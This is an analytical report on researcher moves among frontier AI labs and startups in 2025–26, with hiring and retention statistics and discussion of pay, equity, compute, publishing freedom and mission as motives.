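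Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said that he was joining Anthropic. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh) reports that he had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jumper works on AI for science, and *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) links his hiring to Anthropic's plans to do more in biology. His move is part of the same competition between labs, but it is not evidence of a shortage of people who can train coding agents.

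Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel fit that description better. On June 24 Bloomberg reported that they were planning to leave Google for Anthropic. Adler had worked on Google's coding effort and Pritzel on pre-training, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Both had also worked on AlphaFold, and by late August Fortune (2026) listed them among those who had followed Jumper out of Google. Three AlphaFold colleagues therefore chose Anthropic within about a week. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* notes that one prominent hire can lead to others, and this looks like an example, though the three may simply have judged the two companies the same way.

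Google DeepMind had been losing people to Anthropic for some time. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, after seven years at Google. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was joining for a year to continue that research. His move attracted far less attention than Shazeer's or Jumper's, and many others probably attracted none, so a list of famous names is a poor guide to how many researchers have moved.

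### The cofounders of Thinking Machines

Some researchers have moved so often that it is hard to say which company they belong to. Four of them cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched in February 2025. The lab hired researchers from other companies before it began losing its own. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, left Anthropic that month after about half a year there and became the lab's chief scientist. Many of his new colleagues came from OpenAI.

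Andrew Tulloch was the first of the four cofounders to leave. He had spent about 11 years at Meta and then worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 at OpenAI. After turning down an offer from Meta, he rejoined the company in October 2025. He left for Anthropic in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Star AI Researcher Leaves Meta and Joins Anthropic* (2026, in Ukrainian). The article repeats another news site's report and includes no statement from Tulloch or either company, so this move is less certain than most of the others.

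According to the same account, Tulloch is working on inference and on making training more efficient. Inference matters to reinforcement learning because it is how a model in training produces its attempts at tasks. Making it faster lets a lab's models practice more on the same chips. By then, Tulloch had fresh knowledge of Meta's methods, but what he knew of OpenAI's was well over a year old.

Barret Zoph began at Google, where he and Quoc Le published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They trained one neural network to design others, rewarding it according to how well each design performed. Zoph later became OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training, and left in 2024 to become chief technology officer of Thinking Machines.

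Thinking Machines dismissed Zoph in January 2026. Kahn reports allegations of poor performance and misconduct. Zoph denies that either was the reason and says Murati had learned he already planned to leave. OpenAI immediately rehired Zoph, a leading post-training specialist, to head enterprise sales rather than do research. He left again in June and joined Google DeepMind in August, where he returned to reinforcement learning and post-training.

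Luke Metz also went back to OpenAI in January. Seven months later he moved to Meta, where he reports to Wang, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, which cited a source who had confirmed the hire to Axios. Meta hasn't announced what he will work on. An anonymous X account that follows staff changes at AI labs posted the news first, and reporters confirmed it afterwards.

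Lilian Weng, who is reportedly returning to OpenAI, was the fourth cofounder to leave Thinking Machines Lab in a year, by Axios' count. The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement, which is similar to Karpathy's work at Anthropic. Both companies would then have well-known researchers working on the use of AI in AI research.

Together, the four made seven moves between October 2025 and September 2026. Three were to OpenAI, two to Meta, one to Anthropic and one to Google DeepMind. Counting hiring announcements therefore overstates the number of people who moved. OpenAI kept only one of the three it hired. Thinking Machines continued without the four and in July 2026 released Inkling, a large open-weight model that it conceded was not the best available.

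### Startups as a destination

Reinforcement learning specialists have often left to start companies instead of joining rival labs. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo and its successors, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 after nearly 13 years to run Ineffable Intelligence. Most of the six "cofounders" who joined him by September share his background. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, led it for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Chris Apps and Wojciech Czarnecki also worked on AlphaStar.

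Lasse Espeholt, the fourth recruit from DeepMind, helped build weather-forecasting models and had earlier led development of IMPALA, a system for running reinforcement learning across many machines. Alexandre Laterre was head of research at the AI company InstaDeep. Heather Gorham, the sixth hire, was a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in Ineffable. Ineffable confirmed the six hires after the recruits had changed their LinkedIn profiles.

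Those profiles can change quickly. On August 27 Fortune listed Czarnecki as chief technology officer of Fundamental, and 11 days later he was a cofounder of Ineffable. Either he moved between those dates or the list was already out of date when it appeared, which is a risk of tracking this market through public profiles.

Reflection AI is an earlier company of the same kind. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to found it in 2024, and Antonoglou had worked directly with Silver on AlphaGo. Reflection began with coding agents, which suited the founders' background because code, like a game, is easy to score. It later set out to build large models that anyone can download.

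The most senior group to leave Google did so in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean and Ghemawat designed much of the software that lets Google run one job on thousands of machines. Vinyals and Le had both worked on reinforcement learning. Vinyals led the AlphaStar project, and Le worked with Zoph on using reinforcement learning to automate a part of AI research, the design of neural networks. Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

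SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Google had announced Dean was leaving to start a company, though some websites have claimed that he joined Anthropic. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were Gemini's three technical leaders, and all announced their departures within seven weeks. On the day of Dean's announcement, Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and handed its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

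These departures differ somewhat from Shazeer's because Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. Google has a similar arrangement with Ineffable. If either startup succeeds, Google will profit as a shareholder and supplier, and it may hear about promising results before its competitors do. But it can no longer assign Dean or Silver to fix a problem with Gemini.

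Startups also lose whole teams to larger companies. In June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the Transformer. Axios called this the expected consolidation of startups and distinguished it from Shazeer's and Jumper's moves between labs. Hires like Nvidia's may be weaker evidence of who is winning, because researchers whose startup is running short of money or computing power may have few other choices.

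### The Chinese market

China has a similar market, where the most visible departures have been from the largest employer, TikTok's owner ByteDance. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, its model-building group, over about a year, according to Jiemian News figures quoted in Tech Planet's *The Great Migration of AI Talent at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba* (2026, in Chinese). Nearly 30 of them went to one large Chinese company, which Tech Planet doesn't name. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), ChinaTechNews' English version of the story, identifies it as Tencent, the owner of WeChat. The named cases are consistent with that. Feng Jiashi, who had led research on visual models at Seed, now heads a Tencent team that works on models for images and other media, and the infrastructure specialist Zhang Chi moved there too. A smaller group went to Alibaba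 to strengthen its reinforcement learning and training infrastructure. A recruiter told Tech Planet that ByteDance's losses look worse than they are because it employs so many AI staff, and that ByteDance and Tencent's model teams also take in the most people who change companies. The same recruiter described DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as much more stable.

Some leaders of Chinese AI research came back from the United States. Wu Yonghui, a former vice president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead Seed's research. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, went to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of a combined model department in July 2026. Pang Tianyu, who led reinforcement learning for Tencent's multimodal models, resigned in November after less than nine months. Yu Bowen, who led post-training for Alibaba's Qwen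 models, left at about the same time as the team's technical lead, Lin Junyang, who founded an agent startup called Pragmatik Labs. Liu Jing, who led post-training for Baidu's Ernie models, left for the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. Many people starting companies in China now build agents, coding tools or robots instead of general-purpose models, and the recruiter estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford pre-training year after year.

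## What do the counts of moves show?

Most moves never reach the news, so a few data companies and academics have tried to count them from public career profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. These profiles list employers, job titles and dates, which is enough to estimate how many researchers a lab hires and loses, and where the leavers go. All the counts show Anthropic winning people from its rivals, but the numbers vary widely, mainly because each count covers different people over a different period.

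### Zeki Data's count

The most detailed recent count is by Zeki Data, a British data company, whose results Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki followed 20,900 people at 10 companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It counted scientists in research or applied roles, engineers who work on research, machine learning or deep learning, and anyone with the title "member of technical staff". It left out managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff and people in customer-facing roles, so some of the best-known departures from Google may not appear in its figures. It may also have missed researchers without public profiles. Zeki Data (2025) calls its dataset proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it classified people.

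Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio: the number of people a lab hires in a period divided by the number who leave.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth in these roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

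DeepMind is still hiring about two people for each one who leaves. That ratio has fallen steeply from 12, but the starting and final figures are both uncertain. Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind during the starting quarter, which would have inflated the ratio if Zeki counted Brain researchers who updated their profiles as new hires. The final quarter wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data. The other labs' ratios cover all of 2025, so they aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's.

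Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that an unusually large number were starting their own companies and bringing friends with them.

DeepMind's position has weakened most in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which Zeki treats as one region. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the sharpest fall Zeki recorded for any major lab in any region. Zeki estimates that hiring across the sector grew 23% a year. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate, DeepMind also hired about 30% fewer people there in 2025–26 than in 2022–23. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI benefited most. In Asia-Pacific, ByteDance, Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI are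 gaining share.

Zeki also compared the specialisms of the people who joined and left DeepMind over 12 months. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind probably has more of these specialists than a year ago, even if they make up a smaller part of its staff. If it hired two people for each one who left, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left, so Nolan is wrong to call this a net loss. Computer vision specialists also made up a larger share of leavers than of joiners, while the reverse was true for robotics and machine learning for science.

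By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so the loss averages about 11% a year, which looks less dramatic than the total. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from the venture capital firm SignalFire puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%.

### What a ratio hides

A high ratio can mean that few people leave, or just that the lab is hiring fast. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. The first grows by 20%, so it has to hire 30% (20% to grow and 10% to replace the leavers), and its ratio is 30/10, or 3 to 1. The second grows by 150%, so it hires 160%, and its ratio is 16 to 1. Yet people are equally likely to leave either lab. In general,

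ratio = 1 + (growth rate / departure rate)

where both rates are percentages of the headcount at the start of the year.

The formula gives a rough check on whether growth alone explains Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's headcount has grown about 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI's. If both labs lost the same percentage of their people, OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 would imply a ratio of about 8.4 at Anthropic, but Zeki found 22. Under the formula, the ratios of 22 and 5.7 imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its researchers and engineers in 2025 and OpenAI about 21%.

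Those percentages are rough, because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years while the ratios cover only one. A lab that more than doubles every year also has many new employees, who have had little time to leave. Still, the gap is wide enough that Anthropic probably retains employees better than OpenAI does.

The fall in DeepMind's ratio is harder to interpret. If 10% of staff leave each year, a lab with a ratio of 12 is growing by 110% a year, and a lab with a ratio of 2 is growing by 10%. So DeepMind's ratio could have fallen because the lab's growth slowed, even if staff were no keener to leave. Current and former staff did tell Nolan that morale was sinking, which is better evidence than the ratio that staff had become keener to leave.

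### SignalFire's numbers from 2025

Many articles about this market rely on an older source, SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. The report also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Meta figure is for the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately.

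Differences in lab size account for some of the imbalance in moves. Suppose one lab has 6,000 people and another has 1,000, and 1% of each lab's staff move to the other. Sixty people leave the larger lab and ten leave the smaller one, a ratio of 6 to 1, even though both staffs are equally likely to switch. If the ratio were 11 to 1, people at the larger lab would be only about 1.8 times as likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger team explained part of the difference, but still described engineers as "8 times more likely" to leave OpenAI. That wording suggests a difference in individual behaviour, which raw counts of moves can't establish. Anthropic was also expanding quickly and had more jobs to offer for its size.

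The retention rates have a different problem, which is that Anthropic's 80% describes a small group. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. MokaHR, which publishes guides to hiring, puts the company's 2022 headcount at 192. In a group of 200, Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind would amount to four people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is more likely to reflect a real difference, and it fits the gap in departure rates implied by Zeki's later figures.

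People have kept repeating the 80% figure as if it were current. MokaHR lists it beside an early-2026 headcount of about 2,500, most of whom joined after the group SignalFire measured. SignalFire's website later listed its article on the figure, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), under the date January 2026. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) also changed the figure's meaning by describing it as the rate for people hired "over the last two years", when SignalFire had measured people hired at least two years earlier.

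SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update these figures, but it does give the mix of jobs at six frontier labs, where human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of staff, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) also found a fast increase in advertised "go-to-market" roles, such as sales. A new retention rate for everyone at Anthropic would therefore reveal less about its researchers than the old one did.

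SignalFire's hiring ratio is hard to reconcile with Zeki's. Its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were expanding their engineering teams two to three times as fast as they were losing people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives the Meta figure as two engineers hired for each one who left. That is fairly close to Zeki's figure of 3 for Meta, but SignalFire's range of two to three is far below Zeki's 22 for Anthropic.

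The two firms' figures differ partly because SignalFire included ordinary software, infrastructure and data engineers, while Zeki concentrated on research and advanced engineering. But SignalFire's own figures for Anthropic don't fit together well. Keeping 80% of people for two years means losing about 11% a year, and at that rate, three hires per departure would mean growth of only about 21% a year. Anthropic was growing much faster. SignalFire may have missed recent recruits who hadn't updated their profiles, or people may have begun leaving more often since the early group joined. Semafor cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were still fairly small and young.

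### A longer record of AI hiring

Academics have used similar data to study a much larger group of people over a longer period. In October 2026, Li, Zheng and colleagues published *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, which covers moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and analyzed moves within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, and counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left matched at least one of them. They used all other moves as a baseline to compare AI hiring with hiring in general.

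AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most received 55.8% of AI moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated in 2022.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much past hiring helps a company hire more. In their model, a company's rate of new hiring is proportional to k^α, where k is the number of people it has already hired. If α = 1, a company with ten times as many past hires attracts ten times as many new ones. In the United States, α was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for other workers, so that company would attract about 11 times as many new AI workers and about 9 times as many other workers. The advantage was larger in Southeast Asia, where α was 1.239 for AI workers and the company would attract about 17 times as many.

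Yet the leading companies changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. The researchers ranked companies with PageRank, which scores a company higher when it hires from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth for AI moves were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other moves.

Both results may be partly due to the small number of moves in the data. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight companies in the data made any AI hires, and they all made the same number, so concentration could only rise. When there are few moves, a handful of hires can also move a company into or out of the top tenth.

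The study covers a very different market from the one in which frontier labs compete. It includes only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic and counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet. Its ten most central American companies for AI hiring in 2022 include Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase. Keyword searches of this kind find AI workers almost everywhere. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used one to identify about 1.2 million AI workers in the United States, nearly 60 times the number of people Zeki followed at its 10 companies.

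Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 partly because Revelio's coverage of job changes gets worse after that year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their study ends just as the present competition began. If profile data for 2023 were too patchy for a study published in 2026, Zeki's ratio for the summer of 2026, calculated that August, may well be unreliable too, even though Zeki uses a different dataset.

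### What career profiles can't show

The movement towards Anthropic is fairly clear in both SignalFire's data for 2023–24 and Zeki's for 2025–26. Zeki's data also show Anthropic and OpenAI growing much faster than DeepMind. Li and colleagues provide good evidence that AI hiring was becoming more concentrated before the latest rush. But these counts don't distinguish a researcher who redesigned a lab's training method from one who has just learned to run it, so DeepMind could hire two people for each one who leaves and still be worse off.

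Profiles don't record why people left. Hurd links DeepMind's decline to its tighter publication rules, but the counts show only that the two happened at about the same time.

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how hiring affects companies. They found that when a company's position in the AI hiring network improved by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for its size and other characteristics. The link with earnings was weaker. They acknowledge that good business prospects may attract both researchers and investors, so the hiring may not have caused the rise in value. Their figures also cover companies of every kind and have little to do with whether a lab's next model will be better.

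None of these counts separates reinforcement learning or coding-agent specialists from everyone else. Zeki's language-model category covers people who work on any stage of training. Li and colleagues include "reinforcement learning" in their list of terms, but group it with "speech recognition" and "virtual reality", and they put "coding assistant" in the same category as "self-driving cars". Someone who trains coding agents may not match any of these terms, because the job title on their profile is often just "member of technical staff".

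## What draws researchers to one lab over another?

Researchers who change labs seldom say much about why. Noam Shazeer said only that he was excited and looked forward to working with an "exceptional team", in an announcement quoted in The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from anonymous interviews with a few employees at a time, and from chief executives describing the appeal of their own companies. There doesn't seem to be a large recent survey of why frontier-lab researchers moved.

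Employers can prompt the reasons researchers give for joining them. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down that Anthropic's responsible approach to AI safety was the main reason, according to CFi's *Anthropic CEO Uses Rejections to Push Rivals on Safety* (2026, in Chinese). He says in Fore (2026), *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it". Many of the new hires no doubt mean it, but a reason an employer has asked for is weaker evidence than a volunteered one.

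### Pay

Around 2023, pay for top-level software engineers had passed $700,000 a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. In 2025, Meta offered researchers packages worth as much as $300 million over four years, an average of $75 million a year and more than 100 times the earlier figure.

The best-known figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is also the most disputed. Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered such bonuses to OpenAI staff. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value a company creates, according to Ning (2026, in Chinese), *The Sky-High Pay of AI Talent*. Ning also quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *Silicon Valley Throws Money, China Crosses Fields* (Zhong,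 2026, in Chinese) notes that Meta's technology chief and some of the recruits denied it too. One recruit, Lucas Beyer, wrote on leaving OpenAI's Zurich office that "we did not get 100M sign-on".

The distinction matters to a recruit because a signing bonus is cash on arrival, while stock usually vests, so an employee earns it in instalments by staying. Meta could therefore have offered packages worth $100 million without paying anyone $100 million up front. Both sides had an interest in their version, since Altman wanted Meta to look as if it had to buy people and Meta didn't want $100 million to become the going rate.

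The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, then at Thinking Machines. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's share price rose extraordinarily. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called that description inaccurate and said the value of any package depended on the stock. Tulloch turned the offer down and joined Meta a few months later, but the published accounts don't give the terms he accepted.

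OpenAI gave its staff more stock than other labs did, let new employees' options vest sooner, and paid some people bonuses of up to $1.5 million to stay. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said Google also gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses.

Anthropic refused to match individual offers. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company assigns each new employee a level that determines their pay, and negotiates neither. Amodei argued that an employee shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard" and hits their name. The policy also spared Anthropic a bidding war with Meta, a much richer company, so fairness may not have been the only reason for it.

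Anthropic refuses to match offers, but it still pays well. Its staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which is nearly $1.3 million a year. The company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Stock presumably makes up most of the difference.

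Headlines often compare these figures as if they were all the same kind of money:

| Employer | Reported amount | Salary, stock or conditional? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, largest packages | Up to $300 million over four years | A mix that included large cash bonuses and compensation for stock given up elsewhere | DeepLearning.AI |
| Meta, a former Apple researcher | More than $200 million | Total package | Shibu |
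| Meta, Tulloch's first offer | Up to $1.5 billion | The maximum depended on bonuses and the share price | DeepLearning.AI, citing *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI, average employee | About $1.5 million | Stock | Zhong |
| OpenAI, selected staff | Up to $1.5 million | Retention bonus | DeepLearning.AI |
| Google DeepMind, senior researchers | $500,000 to $2 million a year | Annual pay, without a breakdown | Zhong |
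| Anthropic, staff engineers | $320,000 to $405,000 a year | Base salary only | Fore |

Pay clearly attracts some researchers, since Meta had a disappointing model in 2025 and still hired well. It explains less about how a researcher chooses between two labs that both want them, because both will usually pay enough to make that person rich.

### Comparing two offers

Suppose a researcher has two offers. Offer A is $20 million over four years. Offer B is $4 million in salary over the same period, plus startup stock worth $10 million at today's price. If the stock ends up at m times today's price, offer B is worth, in millions of dollars,

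4 + 10m

This equals 20 when m = 1.6. Offer B therefore wins only if the stock rises to more than 1.6 times its present price, before tax, risk and the chance of leaving early. Over four years that takes growth of about 12.5% a year, which sounds modest for a successful AI company. Several things make it harder:

- Startups issue new shares to raise money. If today's shareholders end up with 80% of their original share of the company, its total value has to double (1.6 / 0.8) for the share price to rise 1.6 times.
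- The $10 million may be in options to buy stock at today's price, which are worth only the increase. Offer B then comes to 4 + 10(m − 1), and the price has to reach 2.6 times today's.
- The stock may become worthless. If the chance of that is 30%, the price has to reach about 2.3 times today's in the remaining cases for the offers to be equal on average. Ning warns that ordinary employees can lose out in this way in a licence-and-hire deal.
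- A researcher who leaves after two years might get half of each offer. The stock still has to reach 1.6 times its starting price, but doing so in two years takes growth of about 26% a year.

Anthropic's stock cleared all of these hurdles within months except the one for options. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by early June, after a $65 billion funding round. If the June figure includes that money, as is usual, the shares that existed in February had risen to about 2.4 times their earlier price, ignoring any new stock for employees. At that price, offer B would have been worth about $28 million. But researchers choosing an employer in February didn't know the stock would rise this much, and few startups will do as well.

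### Equity before a stock market listing

Google and Meta are already publicly traded, so their shares are unlikely to multiply in value quickly. Shares in a private lab approaching its initial public offering (IPO) might, and its staff can expect to sell them fairly soon. One DeepMind employee told Nolan, "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Current and former staff also named such stock among the reasons for leaving in Nolan's later article on DeepMind's hiring data. These accounts are some of the better evidence on motives because the sources were describing their own colleagues. But each article relied on only four or five such sources, and some may have appeared in both.

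Anthropic employees could gain a lot from their equity. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Employee options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest over time) covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at that price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

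That average overstates what most employees have. The total doesn't subtract what people must pay to exercise their options, and some of the stock may not have vested. Early employees also hold far more than recent ones. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. Someone who joined shortly before the listing, with stock priced near $83, had gained about 26% by early December, when the shares traded near $105. The shares would have to reach about $133 for offer B to be the better one.

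In *Anthropic's S-1*, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to go public next year, so the appeal of pre-IPO stock may now favor OpenAI. If such stock does attract researchers, more of them should choose OpenAI over Anthropic in the coming months.

### Computing power

Researchers care about computing power because it limits how many ideas they can test. An experiment that takes 100,000 GPU-hours, like the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, would take a researcher about three weeks with 200 GPUs and six weeks with 100.

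The number of chips per researcher matters more to a candidate than a company's total. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new group would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". This was advertising, and even an accurate average wouldn't show how many chips each researcher can use, because a lab's main training run can occupy most of them while everyone else shares the rest. A candidate needs to know who decides on the allocation and whether that person can change it later.

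Google can reallocate computing power suddenly. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when a project underperforms, the company's usual response is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". According to one unconfirmed account, Google took computing power from Shazeer's project shortly before he left. That would be an obvious reason to leave, but Shazeer hasn't publicly given it as his, and OpenAI may have appealed to him anyway.

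Axios found that top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power, but the survey evidence for its importance is weaker. *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a 2023 survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that they were more likely to see a shortage of skilled people as their main constraint than a shortage of computing power. However, the survey covered the whole field and predates the present competition, and people who train frontier models need far more chips than most respondents did.

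Avi Verma and Ethan Knight left Meta within weeks of joining, even though it had plenty of chips. They returned to OpenAI, which also has many, so computing power may still have mattered to them. A researcher may require a certain minimum of computing power and then choose among the labs that offer it for other reasons.

### Freedom to choose problems and to publish

DeepMind attracted many academics by letting them work on long-term problems and publish the results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month hold on some generative AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting from them. Nolan adds that these changes made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable methods. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

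The lab was also turning towards products. Over the year to July 2026, it reassigned most of the original AlphaFold 2 authors, some to Gemini-related work, according to the Financial Times. A former engineer told Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", but that Google then suddenly asked them to build products.

This probably explains why some people became unhappy at DeepMind better than it explains where they went. Many who left joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep commercially important methods secret. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish freely would do better at a university. Startups such as Ineffable and Discovery Loop give researchers, especially founders, more freedom to choose their problems, but they have trade secrets too.

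Some engineers at Google wanted a stronger push on coding products, which might not have satisfied colleagues who missed open-ended science. Three of the engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's failure to make coding a priority, and one thought the company had been too busy protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT.

Freedom can also mean permission to pursue a particular subject. Nicholas Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic to continue his research on attacks against AI models. A researcher like him may care less about a lab's general openness than about whether its managers value his subject.

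### Colleagues and managers

Researchers often move together, as Wei and Chung have done twice. Their second joint move suggests that they wanted to keep working together, though friends may also move together just because they receive similar offers at the same time.

Recruiters try to create that sense of belonging before candidates sign. Cursor holds daily meetings about some candidates and opens a private chat channel for each of its main targets, according to IT Home's *Throwing Money Is No Longer Enough* (2026, in Chinese), which draws on a Business Insider report. When the company's head of recruiting, Matt Ward, learned that one candidate had trained as a classical violinist, he had the company buy the candidate an unusual stringed instrument. Zuckerberg took soup to an OpenAI employee he wanted to hire, and OpenAI later began delivering soup to candidates. IT Home suggests that money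 alone may no longer be enough to win such people, though nobody knows how many would have come without the gifts.

Managers also matter. DeepMind staff told Nolan that Google cofounder Sergey Brin was very hands-on, while Hassabis was rarely seen in the Gemini area. A former employee contrasted Hassabis with Amodei, whom people described as more inspiring. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

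The same staff described exhaustion. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks because the team felt it had to catch up, said that people burn out under constant pressure. That is a reason to leave DeepMind, but it may not be a reason to join another frontier lab, where the hours are unlikely to be much shorter. Researchers rarely cite workload publicly as the reason for a move, but Lilian Weng did when she gave up being a cofounder for the sake of her health.

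### Belief in the mission

Amodei says that mission is why Anthropic's staff resisted Meta. Many turned down its offers and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", he said in an interview quoted in Burleigh's (2025) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*. He called the episode a "unifying moment" and said that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought. Zuckerberg's list of 11 recruits partly fits the claim, since it included seven people from OpenAI and only one from Anthropic. But OpenAI was larger, and Meta particularly wanted people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

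Refusing Meta was also less of a financial sacrifice than it looked, and somebody who cared only about money might have stayed at Anthropic too. The company was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, up from $61.5 billion earlier in the year, so its employees had good reason to expect their stock to rise. After the IPO, CFi put the company's value at $1.35 trillion, about eight times $170 billion. An employee with $10 million of stock in the summer of 2025 could therefore have had nearly $80 million by the end of 2026, before dilution.

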